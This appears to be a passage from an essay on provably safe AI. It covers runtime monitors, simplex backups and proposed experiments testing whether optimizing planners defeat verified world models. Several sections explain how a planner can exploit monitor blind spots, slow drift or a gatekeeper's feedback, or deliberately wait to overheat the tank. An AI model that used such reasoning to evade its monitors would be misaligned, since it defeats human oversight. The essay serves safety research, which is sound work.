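Suppose the gatekeeper has approved the four-minute burst of steam with the drain shut, starting at 40 degrees. The original model predicts 41.5 to 42.2 degrees after the first minute, but the liquid is at 43. A thermometer accurate to 0.2 degrees then shows at least 42.8, which is above the predicted range even allowing for thermometer error. The monitor raises an alarm and the backup closes all the valves, without anyone having to know why the liquid warmed too fast. The liquid stays at 43 degrees instead of reaching 52 three minutes later.

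### The simplex architecture

A fallback is useful only if a safe one is available at every moment. The simplex architecture, mentioned earlier, provides this by switching from an unverified controller to a simpler backup while a rescue is still possible. In the original version, engineers must prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. Their system repeats these steps:

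1. The advanced controller proposes the next command. For the tank, the planner proposes valve settings for the next minute.
2. The backup controller writes a sequence that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety. Here it adds "close all valves".
3. A decision module checks the sequence in a model. Every state along the way must be acceptable for every disturbance the model allows, and it must be safe to repeat the last command forever.
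4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the previous one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

In the safety proof, the system starts with a safe sequence, and what remains after its first command is still safe. Since the module replaces a stored sequence only with another safe one, the system always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers propose. The theorem therefore holds even for a planner whose goal is to overheat the tank. But the module checks sequences in a model, which Mehmood and colleagues assume is accurate.

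For the tank, the check covers one minute of steam instead of an eight-hour shift, so the uncertainty has little time to grow. If the thermometer reads 46 degrees, a minute of steam takes the liquid to at most 46 + 0.2 + 2.2 = 48.4 degrees, and closing the valves keeps it there. At a reading of 47.8, the maximum would be 50.2, so the module blocks the steam and the valves close.

Frequent measurement also corrects some of the model's mistakes. In the burst with the drain shut, the liquid reaches 43, 46 and then 49 degrees. The module would refuse the fourth minute because 49 degrees is too close to the limit, even without a monitor comparing the earlier readings with the predictions.

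Mehmood and colleagues point out that a module would also be safe if it rejected every proposal. They prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

### Safe modes and finite deployments

The last command in the sequence has to keep the system safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross until people intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the main controller can itself be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the backup has to take the system to a safe state. Some systems may have no such state; a power grid, for example, cannot stop without cutting off its users.

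When a limited deployment, such as one shift, ends in safe mode, engineers can also inspect what the monitor does not measure. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a trade-off in which a shorter deployment is easier to verify but leaves the verifier less time to clear the next one.

### How far ahead to look

Mehmood and colleagues tested their black-box simplex architecture on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup relied on neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the full architecture and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

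Such a system can run close to its limit, in this case with a margin of half a foot. The decision module predicted the flights by simulating a model without disturbances, and a prediction error larger than the margin could have broken the separation requirement. The aircraft would still have been far outside the 500 feet that defines a near collision, because the researchers had chosen a larger separation.

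In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the model is wrong. Their wheeled robot had to stay within a metre of its path. They created a fault by reversing the main controller's steering. The decision module predicted the robot's motion under this controller for a set number of 0.05-second steps and switched to a backup if recovery would no longer be certain.

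When the simulated robot behaved exactly as the model predicted, one step was enough. In four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. Later tests used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally a real robot. The table combines the results for circular paths. The simulations used one of two backups at a time, and some tests on the real robot switched between them.

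| Steps predicted | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot | Violations on the real robot | Backup interventions on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 | 48 |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 | 129 |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 | 70 |

A small error in the model was enough to make the check fail, even though the check was sound for the model. Looking further ahead compensated for the model error because the backup took over earlier, which left a larger margin. The module ran quickly, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

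But the researchers found the right number of steps by experiment. Ten steps had looked sufficient in simulation but led to three violations on the real robot, all when the system could switch between the two backups. The faults were also simple reversals of the steering, so these tests cannot rule out that a planner searching for the manoeuvre from which the robot recovers worst might require a look-ahead longer than 15 steps.

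### What a monitor needs

A monitor with a backup prevents harm if the model's error shows up in something the monitor measures while there is still time to act, and if the backup is safe in reality.

The thermometer measures only temperature, so if some schedules corrode the heating coil, every reading can match the prediction until the coil leaks. The monitor may also be unable to use a learned model's uncertainty as a warning of unfamiliar conditions. *GURU* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents in engineering work, cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which makes them least reliable when a planner has found something unusual.

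There is less time to catch a problem when the system is already near its limit. In the tank example, the module still allows another minute of steam at a reading of 47.5 degrees, and if the drain is shut, the liquid passes 50 degrees before the next reading. Reading the thermometer every ten seconds might not help, because in that time the liquid warms only about 0.13 degrees more than the model allows, which is less than the thermometer's error. Optimizing for throughput shortens the time in which an alarm would be useful, because it keeps the liquid close to the limit.

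The backup can fail for the same reason as the plan. Suppose the reaction in the tank gives off heat above 45 degrees and the engineers do not know it. If the backup closes the valves, the liquid will keep warming. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the backup's world model make weaker assumptions about the environment. A backup that opens the cold feed does not depend on the assumption that only steam adds heat, though the feed must cool the liquid faster than the reaction heats it, and the tank must have room for the added liquid. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, notes that copies of a component remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and therefore recommends different algorithms or sensors.

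A planner can also use up the supplies the backup needs. If it empties the cold-feed reservoir during the shift, the backup cannot cool the tank. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime filters check for immediate hazards such as collisions, not whether a command leaves enough of the budget for later stages. A gatekeeper that relies on a backup therefore has to include the backup's supplies in the system's state.

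### What a monitor can bound

When these conditions hold, a monitor gives a bound that does not depend on the model's detailed predictions. Let *r* be the most the liquid can warm per minute under any circumstances, and let τ be the longest time, in minutes, between a reading and the moment when a backup triggered by the next reading takes effect. If the thermometer is accurate to 0.2 degrees, the liquid stays below 50 as long as the backup takes over whenever the reading reaches

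50 − 0.2 − *r*τ.

With *r* at 3.2 degrees and τ at one minute, the backup has to take over at 46.6 degrees. If τ is ten seconds, it can wait until about 49.2. The bound holds for any schedule and any planner, provided *r* is right, the thermometer is accurate, and the backup stops the warming.

Engineers still need a sound model, but it can be much smaller because it only has to cover the fastest possible warming over a short time, not everything that could happen in a shift. It can still be wrong. For example, an *r* of 3.2 is too low if hot liquid collects in the drainpipe and then warms the tank by 5 degrees in a minute.

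The method also works only if the harm builds up gradually in a measurable quantity, and the harm from a DNA sequence does not.

### Whether a search can get past the monitor

A planner that scores schedules only in the world model does not favor schedules that fall in the monitor's blind spots, because observations in the model always match the predictions.

If the owners train the planner on what happens in the plant, the training steers it away from schedules that set off the monitor, because every alarm closes the valves and reduces throughput. This usefully removes the errors the monitor can detect, but the wrongly certified schedules that remain are those it cannot catch.

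In one variant of the earlier worked example, one plan in a thousand is wrongly certified, and those plans have twice the spread of scores. The best of a million plans is then wrongly certified 99.5 per cent of the time. Suppose a monitor and its backup prevent harm from 99 per cent of wrongly certified plans, whatever their scores. The chance of harm falls to about 1 per cent, but the backup has to take over from nearly every plan the planner chooses. If the owners then train the planner to avoid plans that cause alarms, it picks the best of the remaining plans, of which about one in 100,000 is still wrongly certified. The chance of harm rises to about 8 per cent. With a billion candidates, the chance of harm is about 1 per cent before this training and over 99 per cent after it.

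Training the planner in response to alarms would make its record look much better by stopping the alarms. Engineers can avoid this misleading improvement by correcting the model instead. Each alarm then makes the model more accurate, at least where its errors show up in the measurements.

Slow changes can also stay below the alarm threshold. Drift within the range the model allows is harmless because the proof already covers it, but drift outside that range is dangerous if measurement error masks it. Suppose an unmodelled source warms the tank by 0.3 degrees a minute. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one has to tolerate differences of up to 0.4 degrees, because each reading may be off by 0.2. It can miss the drift for an entire shift, while the tank, running on a fixed schedule that the verifier certified in advance, gets another 3 degrees hotter than predicted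 every ten minutes. Comparing the readings with the prediction from the start of the schedule reveals the drift within three minutes.

No comparison helps if the thermometer itself drifts. Suppose hot schedules leave a deposit on it, so that it reads 0.01 degrees lower after each shift. After 100 shifts, it reads a full degree too low, and a rule that used to keep the liquid at or below 49.9 degrees lets it reach 50.9. Training on measured output may favour schedules that leave more deposit, because the hotter liquid yields more product. If the engineers recalibrate the thermometer every 20 shifts, the error from the deposit stays within 0.2 degrees, which they can add to the margin. A finite deployment here limits the damage from an undetected error, as long as the engineers know how fast the error can grow.

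Deliberate exploitation is harder to stop. A planner that had information about the shut drain and the goal of overheating the tank would wait until the liquid was just below the limit to exploit the error, because the monitor would catch a burst at 40 degrees. A margin of *r*τ protects against this, but an alarm that depends on a mismatch with the model does not.

### Why monitor a system with a guarantee

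Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but in a comment on Ammann's reply to critics he says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". On this view, the proponents' plans for monitoring show that they do not believe they have one.

A proof about a world model gives a conditional guarantee, and the monitor tests part of the condition. The objection would succeed if the guarantee were unconditional. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions about driving conditions still hold, and the car takes backup action if they do not. In the original programme thesis, Dalrymple also recommends monitoring the quantities that the safety certificate depends on, even when the verifier has certified the whole controller.

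Formal methods can make the connection between the model and the real system exact. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from the verified model and proves that they check the right conditions. The proof about the model and the monitors' results during operation together support a conclusion about the real system. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends this to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. Its monitors detect a violation as soon as it appears in the physical measurements. According to the model, the system can then still recover if the fallback acts at once.

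Hatfield-Dodds is still right that a monitor would add nothing if the engineers knew their model was sound. By planning for a monitor, the proponents concede that they will not know this. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than the word suggests, because it holds only if the model is right or is wrong in a way that the monitor detects and the backup can handle. Ammann's programme thesis moves towards this conditional guarantee when it proposes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together as one system.

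The weaker guarantee can still greatly reduce the risk of harm. Suppose the model has the earlier one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the monitor and backup would prevent harm from nine out of ten possible errors. If the model has at most one error, the chance of harm falls to one in ten thousand, however hard the planner searches, because the planner chooses the schedule but not how the model is wrong. If the model has several errors, the chance can be higher, because a schedule that exploits any one error the monitor misses can cause harm.

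## Experiments that could decide the question

The one-in-a-thousand chance of an unsound model is an assumption, and only experiments can show whether engineers do that well. The experiments on learned models varied how hard a planner searched but involved no proofs, while the HACMS attackers faced real proofs but always had six weeks. To decide between the two theses, a test has to use planners of increasing strength whose plans are certified. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of projects for the field, proposes a demonstration of this kind, in which an adversary with specified abilities fails to push a system into a specified unsafe state.

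### A test with four models

Suppose a detailed simulator stands for the world. It follows the temperature and movement of the liquid in thousands of small cells of the heated tank, and it includes the valves, the shared drainpipe and the neighbouring vessel. A schedule breaks the safety requirement if any cell reaches 50 degrees. The gatekeeper has no access to the simulator and checks schedules against a much simpler world model. The experimenters run the whole test with four such models:

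- A model that is accurate on average. Each minute of steam adds 1.9 degrees, the average in the operators' records.
- A conservative model. Each minute of steam adds up to 2.2 degrees with the drain open and up to 3.2 with it shut, and anything else may add up to 0.6.
- The conservative model with one causal variable removed. It leaves out the pipe and the allowance for other causes, so only steam can warm the liquid.
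- A learned model. This is a neural network trained on a year of ordinary shifts, and small enough for the verifier to bound its predictions.

Each simulated shift then goes as follows.

1. The experimenters draw the starting conditions at random, such as the temperature of the liquid and the state of the neighbouring vessel.
2. The planner draws *n* schedules like those the operators would write, ranks them by throughput and submits the best. If the gatekeeper refuses it, the planner submits the next one. If none passes, the backup policy runs the shift.
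3. The simulator carries out the admitted schedule, and the experimenters record the highest temperature and the number of litres.

They repeat this for thousands of shifts with each model at *n* = 1, 100, 10,000 and a million, and measure two things. The first is the share of admitted schedules that overheat the tank. Dividing by all shifts instead would make a gatekeeper that refuses nine shifts in ten look ten times safer than it is.

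The other is the useful performance that the model preserves. Let *Y* be the average throughput with the model, counting no litres from shifts that overheat. Let *Y*₀ be the throughput if the backup runs every shift, and *Y*\* the throughput if the gatekeeper checks schedules in the simulator itself and so refuses only dangerous ones. The share of performance kept is

(*Y* − *Y*₀) / (*Y*\* − *Y*₀).

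If the backup delivers 4,000 litres, the perfect gatekeeper 10,000 and the conservative model 8,800, the conservative model keeps 80 per cent of the perfect gatekeeper's gain over the backup, while a model that refuses everything keeps none of it. The owners have no reason to install a planner that delivers less than the operators do, so the operators' output is a natural minimum. If the operators deliver 8,000 litres, a useful model has to keep more than two-thirds of the gain.

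### What each side predicts

The table shows how the rate of wrongly certified plans should change under each thesis as the search gets stronger. Thesis (a) is that enough search defeats any useful model. Thesis (b) is that a model which errs only on the safe side leaves no wrongly certified plans for the search to find.

| Verifier's model | Critics, thesis (a) | Proponents, thesis (b) |
|---|---|---|
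| Accurate on average | Climbs | Climbs, unless operators limit the search |
| Conservative | Leaves zero at some strength, or the model keeps too little throughput | Zero at every strength, with more throughput than the operators achieve |
| Conservative, one variable removed | Climbs | Climbs if the variable matters, unless a monitor catches the error |
| Learned | Climbs | Climbs, unless operators limit the search |

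The two sides agree about the accurate-on-average and learned models, which are included to check the planners. For example, the accurate-on-average model certifies five minutes of steam from 40 degrees because it predicts a temperature of 49.5, but at the top of the real range the liquid reaches 51. Operators would rarely write such a schedule, while a strong search for throughput usually would. If the rate doesn't climb even with these models, the planners are too weak to exploit anything, and a rate of zero for the conservative model means little.

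A flat zero for the conservative model, with more throughput than the operators achieve, would count heavily against the critics. Thesis (a) covers every feasible model, so a single useful model that no planner can exploit is a counterexample. Critics could still defend a narrower thesis about domains harder than a tank, but they would have to give up the claim that optimization as such defeats world models.

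It would count against the proponents if the rate of wrongly certified plans rose with the strength of the search, or if it stayed at zero only because the gatekeeper rejected almost every plan. A rising rate would show that capable engineers had tried and failed to build a sound model in a favourable domain, though it would not refute the proof that sound models have no wrongly certified plans.

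Other results would be mixed. The rate might be above zero but the same at every strength, which would mean that the model's errors are unrelated to throughput. Engineers could then estimate the risk by testing ordinary schedules. Or the rate might climb only after extra search has stopped being useful. Suppose throughput levels off at 10,000 candidates because the pump is at full capacity, and the rate passes one in 10,000 only at a million candidates. The owners could then stop the search at 10,000 candidates without losing any throughput. But if the rate passes that level at 100 candidates, any further gain in throughput would reduce safety. The best test of the proponents' second line of defence would be to compare the strength at which throughput levels off with the strength at which the rate passes one in 10,000.

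The four models also leave out Hatfield-Dodds's preferred alternative, which is to spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. The experimenters could test it by giving another team the same number of hours and no formal model. This team would list dangers and write rules for refusing schedules, and the experimenters would run the same planners against those rules. If the rules did as well as the conservative model, the proofs would have added nothing in this domain.

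### What the model's builders and the planner know

If engineers derive the conservative model from the simulator's own code, the rate will be zero by construction, and the experiment will measure only throughput. The people who write the model must therefore be independent of the people who write the simulator. The modelers could work from drawings of the plant, the operators' records, and a limited number of trial runs, as real engineers do.

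How much the planner knows about the simulated world matters just as much, and the experimenters can compare three kinds of planner:

- One scores schedules in the gatekeeper's own model and has no information about its errors.
- One learns from the throughput measured in the simulator.
- One has full access to the simulator and tries to overheat the tank.

The hostile planner gives the most information per run because it can search the simulator for any certified schedule that reaches 50 degrees, regardless of throughput. If a long search finds none, the other two planners probably won't find much either. If it finds one, the other two show how often optimizing only for throughput produces such a schedule. With the pipe removed from the model, the hostile planner should succeed immediately for any *n*, while the planner that scores schedules in the model should overheat the tank only by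 accident.

The planner that learns from measured throughput would need 30 billion simulated shifts to score a million candidates for each of 30,000 shifts. The experimenters would therefore have to train a fast approximation of the simulator's throughput for the planner to use instead.

The experimenters should also vary the feedback that planners get from the gatekeeper between shifts. Planners could get no feedback, only the verdicts, or each schedule's predicted maximum temperature. If the rate climbs only when planners learn from the gatekeeper, developers could easily remedy the problem by limiting that feedback.

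Comparing different planners requires a common measure of strength. Counting candidates works for a planner that samples schedules but not for a neural network that writes one directly. Experimenters could instead estimate the share of ordinary schedules that would score at least as well as the one the planner submitted. If one in a million would, the planner has achieved about 20 bits of selection, however it found the schedule. This estimate requires a sample of well over a million ordinary schedules, which is practical as long as scoring each one takes little compute. Computing time is a better measure of the hostile planner's strength, because its schedules may have poor throughput.

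The experiment can produce almost any result, depending on which variable the model omits. Omitting the plant's air pressure might change nothing, while omitting the drain would be disastrous. For a fair test, the experimenters should omit each variable in turn and report how many of the omissions make the rate climb. But real engineers leave out effects that seem minor or that never occur to them, rather than omitting variables at random. The independent modelling team is a better test of this, because the experimenters can see which of the simulator's effects the team missed on its own.

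Finally, the experimenters must decide how to choose the disturbances. A proof about the conservative model covers the worst disturbances the model allows, but a simulator usually draws them at random and so rarely produces the worst case. The difference can matter. In a discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, one participant argues that worst-case bounds on a large language model's rounding errors would be so wide that they would guarantee nothing, so developers have to assume the errors are random. The participant also thinks an adversary who controlled the errors could influence the AI to a dangerous extent. The tank experiment should therefore include runs in which a search chooses the disturbances too.

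### How many runs

If each admitted schedule has a probability *p* of overheating the tank, the probability of seeing no failure in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or about e^(−*Np*). This falls to 5 per cent when *Np* is about 3. So if *N* runs produce no failures, the experimenters can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 3/*N*. To show that *p* is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without a failure at each strength.

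Even a few failures make the target more expensive.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the rate | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*N* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*N* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*N* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*N* | 105,000 |

The proponents' claim also covers every strength at once. If the experimenters test five strengths and want 95 per cent confidence in all five bounds together, they need about 46,000 clean runs at each, or 230,000 in total. At a minute of computing per simulated shift, that takes 160 days on one processor and less than two days on a hundred.

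Showing that the rate rises can take far fewer runs than showing that it does not. In the earlier worked example where wrongly certified plans scored one standard deviation higher, the rate rose from 1.6 per cent at a thousand candidates to 7.6 per cent at a million. About 190 runs at each number of candidates would detect this difference four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent equally reliably would take about 23,500 runs at each. If large effects exist, critics could therefore demonstrate them with a modest experiment, while proponents need a large one to show that there is no effect.

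These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is hard to achieve with a strong planner. From the same starting conditions, it will find nearly the same best schedule each time, so 30,000 runs would amount to testing one schedule. The starting conditions therefore have to vary between runs, and the resulting bound holds only for the range of conditions sampled. A clean result when the planner searches a million candidates also does not imply a clean result at a trillion, unless the engineers have good reason to believe that the model is sound.

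### What a simulator cannot contain

The most serious limit of such a test is that a simulator contains only the effects its builders wrote into it. Nobody simulating Thompson's circuit, for example, would have included the influence of cells with no connection to the output. Experimenters can delete the shared pipe from the gatekeeper's model because somebody put a pipe into the simulator. They can measure the effect of an omission this way, but not how often engineers make one in practice.

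A physical rig does not have this problem. The experimenters could use a small tank of water with a heating coil, three valves and a drainpipe that it shares with a second tank. Wrongly certified schedules would do little damage in a laboratory, since the water would be at 50 degrees. The tank need not resemble a full-size one, because the engineers would be modelling the rig itself. If one run with refilling takes ten minutes, a rig completes 144 runs a day. One rig would need 208 days to complete 30,000 runs, and ten rigs would need three weeks. Ten rigs would complete the full set of 230,000 runs in about 160 days.

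Even so, the rigs measure temperature only where they have thermometers, so a hot spot between two of them would go unnoticed. More importantly, even a huge number of runs on one rig tests only one world model, so experimenters need many models to estimate how often engineers overlook a dangerous effect. If ten teams each model a different rig and no planner finds a wrongly certified plan in any of them, the true share of models with an exploitable gap could still be 26 per cent. Showing that the share is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent models with no such plan found. No one will build 3,000 rigs, so much of the evidence will have to come from verified systems in real use, which people attack for their own reasons and under conditions nobody designed.

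### The bet on an unpickable lock

The most explicit bet on such a system concerns one of the projects in *Provably Safe AI*, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Designers would simulate both the lock and the methods of picking it, then verify a design against them. Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that it would fail. A co-author of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

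- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has formally verified a lock design against mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist.
- If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. He wins if one of them succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail.
- If there are no credible attempts, or it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, each side gives half its stake to charity.
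- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys that resist picking, and the attackers get to study it in advance.

Leaving aside the neutral outcome, the co-author profits on average only if the lock has more than a one-in-eleven (about 9 per cent) chance of succeeding. The co-author later commented that the chance was below 10 per cent, because six months had passed without any relevant physical project starting.

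If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the bet will provide evidence about cost and priorities but not about whether a search can defeat a verified model. A lock that survives would be real evidence for the proponents, since the attackers would be experts who knew the design. But that evidence would cover only one model of one small device, and the result would depend on how long the experts tried.

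The result would also depend on what counts as picking the lock. One commenter asked whether that included using a key-shaped device with electronically adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro replied that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, and that he would prefer a lock in which the part that reads the key is separate from the part that checks it. An attacker would then learn nothing about the correct key from the part they can reach.

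A lock with no proof of security shows why that separation matters. *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (Hackaday, 2026) describes how a lock picker opened a lock that its maker had presented as unpickable. He inserted a blank key and turned it gently, and the pins left marks wherever the blank still had too much metal. He filed down those places and repeated the process until the lock turned, which took more than an hour. The maker had added a plastic pin to prevent this attack, but it made little difference.

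The lock picker learned what to change from each failed attempt, much as a planner can learn from a gatekeeper's refusals. The marks are also an example of an omitted channel. A verifier that modeled only the positions of the pins and the key could prove that no wrong key opens the lock, but the proof would miss the information in the marks on the brass. Hackaday concludes that "unpickable" depends on the definition, since some people would call a lock unpickable if it takes over an hour of filing to open.

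### Attacks on newly verified software

The nearest large test already planned is part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Its cybersecurity call (May 2026) describes eight-week cycles. For six weeks, a "blue team" uses AI to build security software and prove its key properties. An independent red team, which can watch the whole process, then has a week to try to break the result. In the last week, the blue team studies the attack and chooses a harder target. ARIA has chosen eight projects and still accepts applications, which it reviews quarterly.

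The red team would be much stronger than the ones in HACMS, because ARIA expects it to use AI heavily. The call cites two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. If proofs hold against attackers like these, the claim that a strong enough search always finds a way through becomes harder to defend, at least for software.

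ARIA planned to start the cycles in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for at most eight cycles. Eight teams could face about 60 attacks in total. If every attack failed, the chance that a week-long attack breaks such a system could still be 5 per cent. The results would be more informative if the red team recorded how much computing power each attack used and repeated some attacks with ten or a hundred times as much. Plotting successful attacks against computing power would give the curve that the tank experiment aims for.

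The call's claim that software defenders can gain the upper hand does not cover deception of employees, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, or physical side channels, which are leaks through, for example, power use. ARIA also accepts that specifications may be incomplete and that the model of the attacker may omit real attack paths, which is one reason it wants a red team. One suggested project is a program that decides which devices on a private network may connect to each other. Its proof would assume that the network's encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities can be trusted. If the red team broke in by forging an identity, the theorem would still hold even though the network was insecure. A useful report would therefore state whether each successful attack exploited a fault in the proof tools, the specification, or an assumption about the surroundings,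 as Fonseca and colleagues did.

A benchmark that ARIA cites measures how well language models can satisfy a verifier. The models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Because the programs are checked only against the specifications, a program that meets a bad specification counts as a success. Researchers could turn the benchmark into a test of thesis (a) by adding hidden checks of what each program is supposed to do, then seeing whether stronger models produce more programs that pass the verifier but fail the hidden checks.

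### Demonstrations in physical domains

Evidence on physical systems will be scarcer. ARIA (2024) planned £5.4 million for ten teams to prepare gatekeeper applications in such domains and £8.4 million for a second phase, which it later dropped. The team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. The team's work could provide good evidence on whether a careful model of a real operation leaves room for useful plans, which is hard to learn from a simulated tank. To test the effect of optimization pressure, the team would also have to let planners of different strengths submit plans and then check what happened to the deliveries.

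ARIA also funds 22 theory projects on modelling languages and proof certificates. These could make the conservative models easier to write, but they do not test those models against planners. Ammann's programme thesis leaves open whether to launch another call for applications in 2027. An experiment with a set of water tanks and independent modelling teams would be small by the programme's standards, and it would test the proponents' main claim in a domain they chose.
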